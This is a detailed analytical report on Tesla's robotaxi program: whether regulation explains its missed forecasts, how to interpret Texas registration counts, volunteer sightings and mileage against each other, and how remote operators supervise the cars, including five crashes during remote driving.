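Musk made most of the large forecasts conditional on regulatory approval. Paul Miller, an analyst quoted in Forrester's *Tesla’s Q2 2025 Earnings*, called this condition important because approvals take time. Reaching half the US population by the end of 2025 would have been very hard without states that require permits, such as California, so better software alone would not have been enough.

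A conditional forecast can be tested in a place where its condition was met. Under a 2017 law, Texas let cars operate without a human driver if they carried insurance, recorded data and could obey traffic laws, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. Companies did not need state authorization until 28 May 2026, so Tesla needed no state permit for its first 11 months in Austin.

Musk said in May 2025 that Tesla could in theory start with 10,000 cars. Tesla ended the year serving one metropolitan area in Texas, with employees in the cars. If permits had been the main obstacle, it should have spread across Texas while it waited for other states. Fortune (2025) presents the need for a person on board as the obstacle to expansion. Hetzner describes a ride in July 2025 in which the monitor had to stop at a railroad crossing because the car had not detected an approaching train.

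Hetzner also cites the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer project in which Tesla owners log the software's mistakes. They recorded a critical disengagement, meaning the driver had to take over to avoid danger, about once every 340 miles. At that rate, 10 taxis each driving 100 miles a day would need someone to take over about three times a day, and 10,000 taxis about 2,900 times. These numbers are rough, because the volunteers are not a random sample and the taxis were probably running newer software, but they may explain why Tesla kept the monitors.

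On Tesla's October 2025 call, Musk attributed the pace in Austin to caution rather than regulation. He said the company wanted to be "paranoid" about deployment because even one accident would make headlines worldwide. Elluswamy cited regulation only to explain why the Bay Area cars still had someone in the driver's seat.

The later growth of Tesla's Texas fleet is hard to reconcile with the explanation that regulation had kept it small. Tesla had 42 cars on the state's register on the day the authorization rule took effect, and 1,958 about six months later. Before the rule added requirements, the state had required almost nothing, yet the fleet was still small.

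The other states are less clear-cut. On the July 2025 earnings call, Musk said Tesla was getting permission to launch in the Bay Area, Nevada, Arizona and Florida (*Earnings call transcript*, Investing.com). Arizona gave Tesla a ride-hailing permit that November, but a year later Phoenix still had no driverless Teslas. California does restrict Tesla, but by the end of 2025 the company had not applied for the state's driverless permits, which Waymo already held.

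Federal rules on manual controls complicate the Cybercab's rollout, but they do not explain the Model Y's slow start. Musk has also said that a single federal rule overriding state laws would be a big factor in how fast Tesla expands, which may be true for the country as a whole. If Tesla held back in Texas for fear that a bad crash would lead regulators everywhere to act against it, that would be as much a reason to doubt the software's safety record as a complaint about permits.

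Regulation therefore explains some of the gap between the predicted half of the country and the actual two states, but not why Tesla's service stayed small and mostly supervised for a year in a state that required no permit. That year is the most direct evidence in the record on whether the technology was ready.

### The investors' lawsuit

In February 2023 Tesla investors sued in federal court in California, alleging that Musk committed securities fraud by misleading them about when the cars would drive themselves. The judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that his statements were "corporate puffery". In securities law, puffery is optimism so vague that a reasonable investor would not rely on it. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could file a revised complaint.

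The court ruled on whether the investors had described a fraud that the law recognizes. It did not find that the forecasts were accurate, or even that Musk had good grounds for them. US law also gives companies some protection for forward-looking statements that come with adequate warnings. Tesla's head of investor relations opens earnings calls by saying that actual results could differ materially from those discussed on the call.

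Some remarks are more plausibly puffery than others. At Autonomy Day, Tesla showed investors estimates of what owners might earn from their robotaxis, including a gross profit of $30,000 a year per car. When asked about some of those figures, Musk said, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to The Truth About Cars. The prediction of a million robotaxis by the end of the following year is harder to call puffery, because anyone can check it when the date arrives.

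Two later rulings on Tesla's self-driving claims left open whether Musk's dates were reasonable when he gave them. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers in how it named and advertised its driver-assistance features. The October 2026 appeals ruling that blocked customers' class actions depended on whether all the buyers had seen the same statement.

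### Other companies' forecasts

Musk is not the only person to have been badly wrong about this, and most of the others were relying on lidar.

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a high-volume car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. It never launched one. Argo AI, the company developing Ford's self-driving system, shut down in October 2022.

General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary, Cruise, postponed the launch and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

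Waymo's missed target is the most useful comparison for Tesla's, because Waymo still became the market leader. In March 2018, it announced a plan for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars by 2022, enough for about a million trips a day. In 2024, it had only about 700 cars. It now provides 500,000 rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7% of its 2022 target. Tesla's missed dates therefore do not show that its approach will fail.

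Waymo's smaller promises also resemble Tesla's. It said it would open a commercial service in 2018 and did so that December, but with employees behind the wheel. It now aims to give 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026, and in early December it was giving a little over half that many.

### How much weight to give the next forecast

Tesla made two of the five expired forecasts about a very large fleet or a large share of the population, in April 2019 and July 2025. Ford, General Motors and Waymo made the other three, and none of the five came true on time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, estimates the next forecast's chance of success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes so far and *n* the number of attempts. Here it gives 1/7, or about 14%. If the forecasts of April 2025 and January 2026 also fail on 31 December, the estimate falls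 to 1/9, or about 11%.

One in ten is only a starting point. Five cases are very few, and they are not really independent, because the companies were making similar mistakes about the same technology. People also remember spectacular misses better than modest successes, which makes the estimate too low. Tesla now has a working driverless service, which it did not have in 2019 or July 2025, and that is another good reason to raise the estimate somewhat.

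Musk's stated confidence should not change the estimate much, since he was "very confident" in 2019 and is 99% confident about 2027. His predicted dates also tend to get later as time passes. In Dennin's list of his earlier statements, he put full self-driving three years away in June 2015, two years away that December, and one year away in November 2018.

The forecast for customers' cars has moved in the same way. In April 2025 Musk was confident that people would be able to sleep in their own Teslas in many US cities by the end of the year, about eight months away. In October 2026 Elluswamy predicted unsupervised driving in customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027, five to eight months away. The predicted wait was about as long as it had been eighteen months earlier, and the prediction now covered only cars inside Tesla's own zones.

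That narrower promise is also easier to keep, because Tesla could meet it with a small group of owners in Austin, much as it met the June 2025 launch date with about 10 taxis. A limited release in 2027, perhaps a few months late, seems considerably more likely than not. Millions of driverless customer-owned cars by the end of that year would again be a fleet-scale claim, so the odds of about one in ten are a better guide to it.

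## Counting the vehicles

Only Tesla and Waymo know how many of their cars carry riders on a given day. Outsiders have to rely on the vehicle list each company files with the state of Texas, license plates photographed by the public, and the waiting times shown in the app. On 22 September 2026, these sources gave figures for Tesla ranging from 8 to 476 cars, and both numbers circulated as the size of the fleet.

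Counts of registered, observed and active cars measure different things, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as rival estimates of the same number. A registered car is on the state's list, whether or not anyone has seen it. An observed car is one that somebody has seen and logged, perhaps months ago and perhaps in a parking lot, so it may not be active. An active car is one that somebody found carrying riders within a stated recent period, such as the past week.

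### A list that companies keep themselves

Texas publishes fleet sizes because of Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 law on automated vehicles. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The law took effect in September 2025, but the authorization rule became enforceable only 90 days after the final regulations took effect, according to TxDMV's guide for operators, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

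In its application, a company gives its contact details, describes its vehicles, and states that they are insured, are titled in Texas, and can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the driving system fails. It also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. The state must approve an application that complies with the rules, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), a summary by the legislature's staff. The summary mentions no road test. Under the law, automated ride-hailing cars are also exempt from a four-door requirement that would have excluded the two-door Cybercab.

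After approval, the company adds and deletes vehicles itself. The authorization is free and never expires, although the department can suspend or revoke it. The company has 30 days to report any material change to the information it gave, and the department can suspend a company that misses the deadline.

These rules make the list more likely to include idle cars than to omit working ones. Tesla loses nothing by adding a car weeks before it needs it or leaving it listed during repairs, and it benefits from a high total because investors and fans follow the number. Omitting a working car is riskier, and an authorized company gains little by it. Commercial driverless operation without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense, though that penalty concerns companies with no authorization at all.

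The government publishes what the companies enter in the database, so The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) goes too far in calling the database a "government-verified" comparison of fleets. Police officers use it to check whether a particular car belongs to an authorized operator, and a few hundred idle entries don't interfere with that.

The register can also leave out cars that carry riders. It excludes Tesla's cars in Florida and California, and because the law covers only commercial trips without a human driver, a Texas robotaxi with an employee at the wheel apparently need not be on it. Privately owned cars kept for personal use need not be on it either. That exception will matter more once Tesla delivers Cybercabs to customers. Musk has said that owners may be able to add their cars to the Robotaxi network as early as December, according to *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录*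 (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Tesla's guide for emergency crews also no longer includes the statement that Tesla owns every robotaxi. An owner's Cybercab would need no authorization for a trip to the supermarket, but carrying a paying stranger without a driver is commercial, so someone would need authorization for that.

### From 42 cars to 1,958

The first official count, on 28 May 2026, listed 42 vehicles from Tesla and 577 from Waymo, Insurance Journal reported. The Next Web also reported 317 from Avride, a smaller developer, and 35 from Zoox, which Amazon owns. Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Fleetmogging Tesla in Texas* added 47 from Nuro and noted that Avride and Nuro both supply robotaxis to Uber. The count doesn't measure ridership, so it is no evidence that Avride, with more than seven times as many listed vehicles as Tesla, carried seven times as many riders.

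Musk said in 2025 that Tesla's service would have 1,000 cars within a month of starting, according to Dnistran's *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That*, but the Texas list showed only 42. In January 2026 he said that Tesla had "well over 500" robotaxis in Austin and the Bay Area together. That figure and the 42 could both be right, because the Texas list leaves out the Bay Area cars.

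Tesla's total then rose quickly. *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (车圈内参, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina, gave about 314 vehicles at the start of September, when Cybercabs first appeared on the list. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) gave the total three weeks later. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (IT之家, 2026) has the most detailed count for November.

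| Date in 2026 | Tesla, all models | Tesla Cybercabs | Waymo | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 0 | 577 | The Next Web |
| 1 September | About 314 | 45 | Not given | 车圈内参 |
| 22 September | 476 | 67 | Not given | Lambert |
| 17 November | 1,507 | 773 | 1,321 | IT之家 |
| 26 November | Not given | 1,107 | Not given | IT之家 |
| 4 December | 1,958 | Not given | Not given | Texas register |

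Tesla enters its cars in batches. Its Cybercab total stayed at 573 from the end of October until 3:45 p.m. on 17 November, when it added 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y together. Nine days later, on Thanksgiving, it added 285 more. The total therefore showed no growth in the first half of November, then an average of about 53 new Cybercabs a day from 17 to 26 November. Neither rate is a good measure of how many cars started work in those weeks, so it is safer to compare totals a month or more apart.

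The comparison with Waymo has the same problem. Tesla first passed Waymo on 10 November and then fell behind again. The batch of 17 November, which someone submitted as a list, took Tesla from 15 cars behind to 186 ahead.

Waymo's Texas total more than doubled in the same six months, to 1,321 vehicles, made up of 874 Jaguar I-Paces and 447 of its newer Ojai model. Waymo also operates outside Texas. The Next Web put its national fleet at nearly 4,000 in May, and it has expanded since. Tesla's lead in vehicles registered in Texas therefore doesn't mean it has the larger service.

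Tesla's total has still grown fast since May. A quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate from *N*₁ to *N*₂ in *t* days doubles every *t* × ln 2 / ln(*N*₂/*N*₁) days. Tesla's total rose from 42 on 28 May to 1,507 on 17 November, 173 days later, so it doubled about every 34 days on average. From then until 4 December it grew more slowly, at a rate that would double it about every 45 days, but two and a half weeks is a short period for a list that grows in batches.

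At the faster pace, 1,958 cars would become a million after nine more doublings, in about ten months. But the last doubling would require Tesla to add half a million cars in five weeks. IT之家 reports that the plant Tesla plans to build near Berlin would make up to a million Cybercabs a year, starting in 2029. The growth rate will have to fall long before the fleet reaches a million, unless Tesla can add customers' existing cars.

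### Photographs of license plates

Robotaxi Tracker tries to count the cars that people see on the road. Volunteers supply most of its information, and its leaderboards and badges reward the most active contributors.

Someone who sees a robotaxi can report it to Robotaxi Tracker by signing in, entering the car's license plate and service area, and uploading one to three photographs. Reports of Teslas also include the exterior and interior colors. An administrator then checks that the plate has a valid format, the photographs look authentic, the service area is right and the car is not already in the database. Each approved car gets an entry with the date it was first spotted. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, the site deletes the photographs after approval to protect people's privacy, so nobody outside can later recheck the evidence for an entry.

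Later sightings also require a photograph and a date. Riders can also log trips by giving the plate and distance, with a screenshot or photograph as proof. Either kind of report can update the car's last-seen date. The dates of the first and last sightings matter because a car photographed only once, in February, is weak evidence about the fleet in November.

The site separates "rider vehicles", which the public can order through an app, from test vehicles. Administrators classify each vehicle using markings, known test plates, body style and other information they consider reliable. They can easily get this wrong, because the same Model Y may carry riders one day and be used for testing in a new neighborhood the next. The published method dates from April 2026, before the Cybercab entered service, and still lists Cybercab prototypes as an example of test vehicles. Anyone comparing an old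 total with a new one should therefore check whether both include Cybercabs.

Volunteer counts are biased low because volunteers miss cars. If *N* cars are carrying riders and each has a probability *p* of appearing in a logged report during a week, the expected count is *N* × *p*. A count of 20 could mean 40 cars that each had a 50% chance of being reported, or 400 cars with a 5% chance. The probability *p* also keeps changing. It rises when enthusiasts gather for a launch and falls when riders stop finding the trips interesting enough to report, so a service can appear to shrink because it has become ordinary.

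Counts are also likely to be more complete in some cities than in others. The Texas register does not record where a car works, so local figures have to come from the company or from people who see the cars on the street. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, put the number of Tesla cars in the enlarged Houston area at 34 in late October. If that figure is based on sightings, it is a minimum, and a city with few volunteers reporting them could have many more cars than have been counted.

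Robotaxi Tracker's cumulative total for Tesla can exceed the number of cars now in use, even though volunteers have missed some. The tracker's growth chart adds each car on the date of its first sighting, and the published method describes no step that subtracts cars when Tesla retires them or moves them to other work.

The Waymo chart instead uses fleet totals announced by Waymo or reported by major news outlets, because the site's own collection of Waymo sightings is incomplete. Comparing the two lines probably favors Waymo, because its line shows announced or reported totals while the other shows a volunteer count.

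### How many cars a waiting time implies

Robotaxi Tracker also has a method that doesn't rely on sightings. It repeatedly collects the waiting times that Tesla's service quotes at fixed points and calculates the smallest number of cars that could explain them. When the site published the method in April, it was collecting these data only in Austin and the Bay Area.

The calculation finds the median wait at each point from the last 30 minutes of quotes. It leaves out points where the service was unavailable or reported high demand, and limits unusually short and long waits so that one strange quote does not distort the result. It then converts each wait into a distance. If *v* is the assumed speed, *t* the wait and *k* the ratio of road distance to straight-line distance, the car must be within a radius *r* = *vt*/*k* of the rider.

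For example, suppose four sampled points, A, B, C and D, lie at miles 0, 3, 6 and 9 on a straight road, and the quoted wait at each is 8 minutes. With a speed of 18 miles an hour, or 0.3 miles a minute, and a factor of 1.2, the radius is 0.3 × 8 / 1.2 = 2 miles.

The upper bound is the smallest number of cars that can reach every point on time if each car must wait at one of the sampled points. A car at A is three miles from B, which is too far to arrive on time, and every other pair of neighbors is also too far apart. Each point needs its own car, so the upper bound is 4.

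The lower bound is the size of the largest set of points in which no two could share a car, wherever it waits. A and B could share a car parked at mile 1.5, halfway between them. A and C are six miles apart, so they couldn't share one, because it would have to be within two miles of both. Any three points include two that could share a car, so the lower bound is 2.

The site's central estimate is the geometric mean of the two bounds, which in this example is √(4 × 2), or about 2.8. Two cars would be enough if they waited at miles 1.5 and 7.5. The site finds both bounds with quick approximations, which can make the range wider than necessary.

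Changing the wait in the example exposes a more serious problem:

| Wait at every point | Radius | Upper bound | Lower bound | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1 mile | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 minutes | 2 miles | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 16 minutes | 4 miles | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With waits of 4 minutes, both bounds equal 4, the number of sampled points. Tesla could add a thousand cars to that road without raising the estimate above 4. One car at each sampled point always covers them all, so the upper bound never needs to exceed the number of points. The upper bound limits only the minimum number of cars that could explain the waits, and Tesla may have far more.

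High demand causes another error. If more people want rides on a Friday night, waits grow and the estimate falls, even though Tesla may have just as many cars out and most of them may be carrying riders. Points that show high demand instead of a wait drop out of the calculation. The estimate would also fall if Tesla, to be cautious, quoted longer waits than it expects. The method is more useful for tracking whether service in one area is getting better or worse, using the same sampled points at similar hours, than for measuring fleet size.

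The site's homepage has shown a separate estimate of cars that are idle and ready for a new rider. The formula scores the shortest wait and the average wait, gives the shortest 70% of the weight, and scales the result by the square root of the number of points with service. With service at 12 points, a shortest wait of 2 minutes and an average wait of 5 minutes, it gives about 4 cars. Robotaxi Tracker does not say that it calibrated these weights against a fleet of known size. Even if the estimate is right, it excludes cars carrying riders, so a fleet with 4 idle cars could have 100 more in use.

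### How 476 cars became eight

On 22 September 2026, Lambert reported that Tesla's active fleet in Austin had fallen to eight vehicles, about as many as when the service opened in June 2025. He was answering Tesla supporters who cited the growing register as proof that the fleet was expanding. His article gave four numbers, each with a different meaning.

Tesla had 409 Model Ys and 67 Cybercabs on the Texas register, for a total of 476 vehicles. Trackers had matched 265 of them to license plates seen on the road. People had seen 179 in any context during the previous 30 days. Eight had appeared in reports of trips with riders during the previous seven days.

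Of the 476 vehicles on the state's register, 265 had been matched to a sighting and 211 had not. Some of the 211 were probably still waiting to enter service, since the register had grown by 285 in 30 days. Others may have been on the road but unreported. The register also identifies cars by vehicle identification number, while volunteers record plates, so a car could have been seen before anyone linked its plate to its identification number.

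The counts of 179 and 8 cover different periods, activities and places, so the drop between them doesn't necessarily mean the fleet collapsed. The 179 were cars on a statewide list seen over a month, whether driving, parked or carrying someone. The eight were cars seen in Austin over a week with riders inside. A car that Tesla used every day in Dallas could be among the 179 but not the eight.

Test drives and empty trips widen the gap further. Tesla tests its cars on streets before it opens those streets to riders, and it may test new software in cars without passengers. Robotaxis also drive empty between trips and on the way to a charger. A volunteer who photographed one of these cars would add it to the 30-day count, but the car would not count as active until someone reported it with a rider.

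Tesla's mileage provides an independent check. Its cumulative total without a safety monitor was about 1 million miles in early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, and nearly 2 million at the end of the month. That is an increase of about 37,000 miles a day across all its cities. Dividing it by each count shows how far every car would have had to drive if that count were the whole driverless fleet:

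| Count | What it measured | Miles per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | Vehicles on Tesla's Texas list | 78 |
| 265 | Listed vehicles matched to a plate that someone had seen | 140 |
| 179 | Listed vehicles seen in the past 30 days | 207 |
| 8 | Cars logged with riders in Austin in the past 7 days | 4,625 |

A car would have to average 193 miles an hour to cover 4,625 miles in a day. The comparison is imperfect because Lambert's count of eight covers only Austin. But Austin had more driverless miles than any other Tesla city between January and mid-October, according to IT之家. Even if Austin had only a tenth of September's driving, eight cars would each have had to cover about 460 miles a day, or average 19 miles an hour around the clock without stopping to charge.

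The mileage check is limited because Tesla's total may include empty driving. It shows that many more than eight cars were moving without a monitor, but not how many had riders. Sightings help estimate that number. For most of the year, the number of different Teslas that people logged with riders in Austin had been between 20 and 40. It passed 100 in early September, when Tesla invited supporters and influencers to ride in the new Cybercab, and then dropped to eight.

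Lambert noted that far fewer ride videos appeared after the influencers left Austin. Many of the people doing the reporting had left, which explains the drop better than a withdrawal of cars does. If the count had tracked the real fleet, Tesla would have had to take more than nine-tenths of its busy cars off the road within about two weeks, in a month when its driverless mileage doubled.

Robotaxi Tracker's own model for estimating Austin mileage is another reason to doubt the lower figure. Because sightings are sparse, the model treats a car as active until 30 days after its last sighting. A similar rule would have counted 179 cars on the Texas list as active. That may be too many, since a car can leave service the day after someone photographs it, but a seven-day limit only works when people report nearly every active car nearly every week.

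"476 in service" was wrong for a different reason. Lambert was right that a registration is only a database entry and does not show that a car is giving rides. Nobody had reported 297 of the 476 cars during the previous month, and many had joined the list only recently. Counting all 476 as in service assumes that Tesla put each car to work as soon as it registered it. The mileage does not rule out 476 working cars, since each would have driven a modest 78 miles a day.

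If a busy robotaxi drives between 100 and 250 miles a day, covering 37,000 miles in a day would take about 150 to 370 cars across all of Tesla's driverless cities, though some of those cars may have been testing. Even the low end of that range is far more than eight. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, later reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more miles in Austin than Waymo's during one week in October. Tesla would have needed an extraordinary expansion to reach that mileage from eight cars in a month.

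### Tesla's fleet in early December

The same gap between registered cars and cars that people have seen reappeared in late November, with larger numbers. Texas had 1,107 Cybercabs on its register, and riders had logged 518 of them (47%), according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*.

Much of this gap could be due to a delay in spotting new cars. Tesla had entered 285 of those Cybercabs only three days before Hale's article, so volunteers had had little time to find them. Without that batch, the share that riders had logged would be about 63%, assuming that few of the 285 had already been seen. Whenever Tesla adds cars faster than people can photograph them, the percentage falls, even if every new car enters service immediately.

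Some of the cars were idle, though. In mid-November, before Cybercab service had opened in Dallas, a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a parking lot there and a transporter nearby carrying more. Cars like these could appear on the state's list and in volunteers' photographs without having carried a passenger.

Tesla has given one figure of its own for comparison, saying in October that more than 300 Cybercabs were operating in Austin, then the only city where the public could ride in one. By the end of that month it had 573 registered. The dates don't match exactly, and "operating" might include cars without riders, but the two figures suggest that somewhat more than half of the registered Cybercabs were in use.

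By 4 December, Texas had registered 1,958 Teslas of both models, while Robotaxi Tracker had logged just over 1,300 in all of Tesla's markets. The tracker's total includes cars in Florida and California, so its volunteers had missed at least 650 of the cars on the Texas list, and probably many more. The number carrying riders on an ordinary day is probably in the high hundreds or more, but no public source confirms it.

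## Who is supervising the cars

A state register shows that a company is allowed to run a car without a driver, but not whether anyone could stop that car from crashing. Supervision can mean an owner with hands on the wheel or an employee in another city who responds when the car signals for help. For safety, the main question is whether the supervisor can act before a crash or only after the car has stopped.

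### From a driver at the wheel to nobody at all

The table runs from the most supervision to the least. The reaction times assume that the person is paying attention.

| Supervision | Who can prevent a crash, and how fast | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer at the wheel | The customer, by braking or steering within a second or two | Someone in the driver's seat, but not always whether they are watching the road |
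| Employee at the wheel | The employee, equally fast | The same |
| Employee in the passenger seat | The employee can stop the car about as fast, but has no pedals and cannot easily steer | Someone in the front passenger seat |
| Following car | Its crew can see trouble, but needs a radio link to stop the car ahead | A second car close behind, easily mistaken for ordinary traffic |
| Remote driving | At normal speeds, only the software. The remote driver can avoid obstacles while moving a stuck car slowly | An empty front seat |
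| Remote assistance | Only the software. Advice takes seconds to arrive | An empty front seat |
| None | Only the software | An empty front seat |

Protection drops most when the last employee who can stop a moving car gets out, because remote staff mostly help cars that are already stuck. A passer-by's video of an empty Tesla is good evidence that Tesla has removed the safety monitor, but it doesn't show whether remote staff are advising the car, driving it or doing neither.

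No large US service is known to run without human help. Every American operator relies on remote workers for difficult situations, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies that the staff of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, compiled in early 2026.

An employee in the car doesn't prevent every crash either. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride after 16 crashes, all with a monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. An employee who has watched the software drive well for hours may react late when it makes a mistake.

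### When Tesla took the monitors out

When the Austin service opened in June 2025, every car carried a monitor. Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, and Elluswamy said at the time that it was mixing a few unsupervised cars into a fleet that otherwise kept its monitors. Videos of early rides showed another Tesla following behind. In spring, most of Tesla's roughly 50 robotaxis still had an employee in the passenger seat and a handful reportedly did not, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*.

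Crash reports support that account. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* says that Tesla reported 17 robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a monitor present. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Brad Munchen, writing as Motorhead, 2026) found that crashes without a monitor first appeared in May. If Tesla had removed the monitors from most of its cars in January, some of those crashes would probably have appeared sooner.

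Tesla opened its Dallas and Houston services in April 2026 with very small service areas. Around June, volunteers counted three active cars in Houston, seven in Dallas and roughly 16 in Austin, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). When one of the Houston cars crashed in May, Tesla listed its operator as "Remote". The federal form has a separate code for cars with both an in-vehicle and a remote operator, so Tesla was apparently reporting that no employee was aboard. It also listed the operator of a Dallas car as "Remote" in August.

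The change in Austin seems to have been complete, or nearly complete, by late summer. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*, reported on 20 August that the city's fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. Tesla began driving without someone in the car later on faster roads than on city streets. In July, Electrek noted that it did not yet do so on higher-speed routes.

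Tesla's driverless service relied on remote staff in November 2026, and by early December it covered eight cities in Texas and Florida. In the Bay Area, an employee still sat at the wheel. Tesla does not publish how many of its cars carry an employee on a given day, so nobody outside the company can confirm that every car in those eight cities runs without an employee on board.

### What remote staff are allowed to do

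In remote assistance, a person might tell the car that a closed lane is safe to enter, and the car decides whether and how to go. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes. The two are easy to confuse because the same employee might do both at the same desk.

Most developers told Markey that their staff only advise. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said it had designed them not to accept remote steering, braking or acceleration. May Mobility and Zoox also ruled out remote driving.

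Tesla allows remote operators to drive its cars as a last resort. According to its reply to Markey, dated 26 March 2026, the car or a rider first asks for help, and software assigns the request to an operator. The operator can talk to the rider, advise the car, change its path, or send single commands, such as a short nudge forward or a system reboot. If all of that fails, the operator may take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary.

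The 2 mph limit means a remote driver can't take over a car that is about to run a red light at 30 mph. Tesla also wrote that its operators do not connect to cars whenever they choose, so they are not watching each trip and waiting to step in.

Connection delay matters even at low speed. The car keeps moving while the video reaches the operator, the operator reacts, and the command travels back. It covers a distance *d* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃), where *v* is its speed and *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the times those three steps take. With 0.15 seconds of delay each way and a one-second reaction, a car moving at 10 mph covers about 19 feet before it responds. At 1 mph it covers about 2 feet, which is still enough to hit something in a narrow alley.

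The 0.15 seconds in that example is Waymo's median one-way delay for its US staff. Tesla gave Senator Edward J. Markey no delay figures, although they matter more for Tesla than for companies whose staff only advise. His office cites research suggesting that a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous, but no federal standard limits the delay.

Waymo's reply, dated 17 February 2026, describes a service in which a car requests advice and keeps driving itself while it waits. The car usually resolves the problem before anyone answers, and it can reject the advice. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars. Roughly half of the workforce was in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained US staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company wrote that nobody had used it outside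 training.

Although the software does the driving during remote assistance, bad advice from a remote worker can still cause a dangerous maneuver. A Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore unsafe advice, but this one did not.

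### Five crashes with a remote driver

Motorhead found five crashes in the federal reports in which a person was driving a Tesla robotaxi remotely:

- July 2025, Austin: after the car would not move forward, the operator drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury.
- January 2026, Austin: the monitor asked for navigation help, and the operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
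- May 2026, Houston: the operator was guiding the car out of a dead-end street when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.
- August 2026, Dallas: the car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the operator drove it into the SUV at about 0.4 mph.
- August 2026, Austin: the operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

In *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, Lambert (2026) had already counted the same five and quoted Tesla's descriptions of the August crashes. Tesla wrote that the operator "remotely took control" in Dallas and "was in control" in Austin. The Houston wording is a little less direct, but Tesla wrote that the operator "made contact" with the stump while recovering the car, so the count looks sound.

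Anyone repeating the check has to read the written descriptions, because the coded fields can be misleading. Tesla marked only three of the five as "Remote". That code can also apply when the remote person is only able to assist, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the data from June 2025. Searching for the code alone could therefore miss some remote driving and include crashes in which the software was driving.

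Motorhead points out that Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. Under the NHTSA guide, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over, so that entry could be correct even if a person had taken over 20 seconds before the crash.

As Lambert observes, every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but the data consists of crash reports, so it would not include a takeover that ended well. It therefore can't show how dangerous remote driving is. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but a good record in 50,000, given that the cars were already stuck. Tesla has not published the number of takeovers.

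Motorhead's comparison with other companies is more informative. In more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox reports filed since 2021, it found no description of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent listing, has 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers. The listing includes only vehicles that match its own fleet lists, so the totals should not match exactly, but its count does show that Motorhead's sample size is plausible. It can't confirm Motorhead's finding, which depends on what the companies wrote in each report.

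Still, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Remote driving appears in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports, or about 12%. At that rate, 2,700 reports would include more than 300 such crashes. Waymo and Zoox also told Markey that they do not drive their cars remotely, which is consistent with the reports.

Tesla argued that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or emergency crew to arrive. Scraping a dumpster may be acceptable if it clears an ambulance's path. The five crashes show that Tesla's cars sometimes need a human driver to get out of trouble, but not that Waymo's cars get stuck less often, because a stuck Waymo may wait for someone to move it.

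### What Level 4 requires, and who declares it

A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop without relying on a person, but it does not have to finish every trip. A robotaxi that stops safely at a blocked alley and waits for an employee to drive it away can still be Level 4.

Motorhead accepts this and does not treat the five crashes as disqualifying Tesla. A stronger objection would be that Tesla's cars need someone to make the stop safe, for example by noticing that a car has halted on railroad tracks and moving it before a train comes. The five reports don't describe anything like that. Deciding the question would take records of where cars stop, why and for how long, including the many stops that never lead to a crash.

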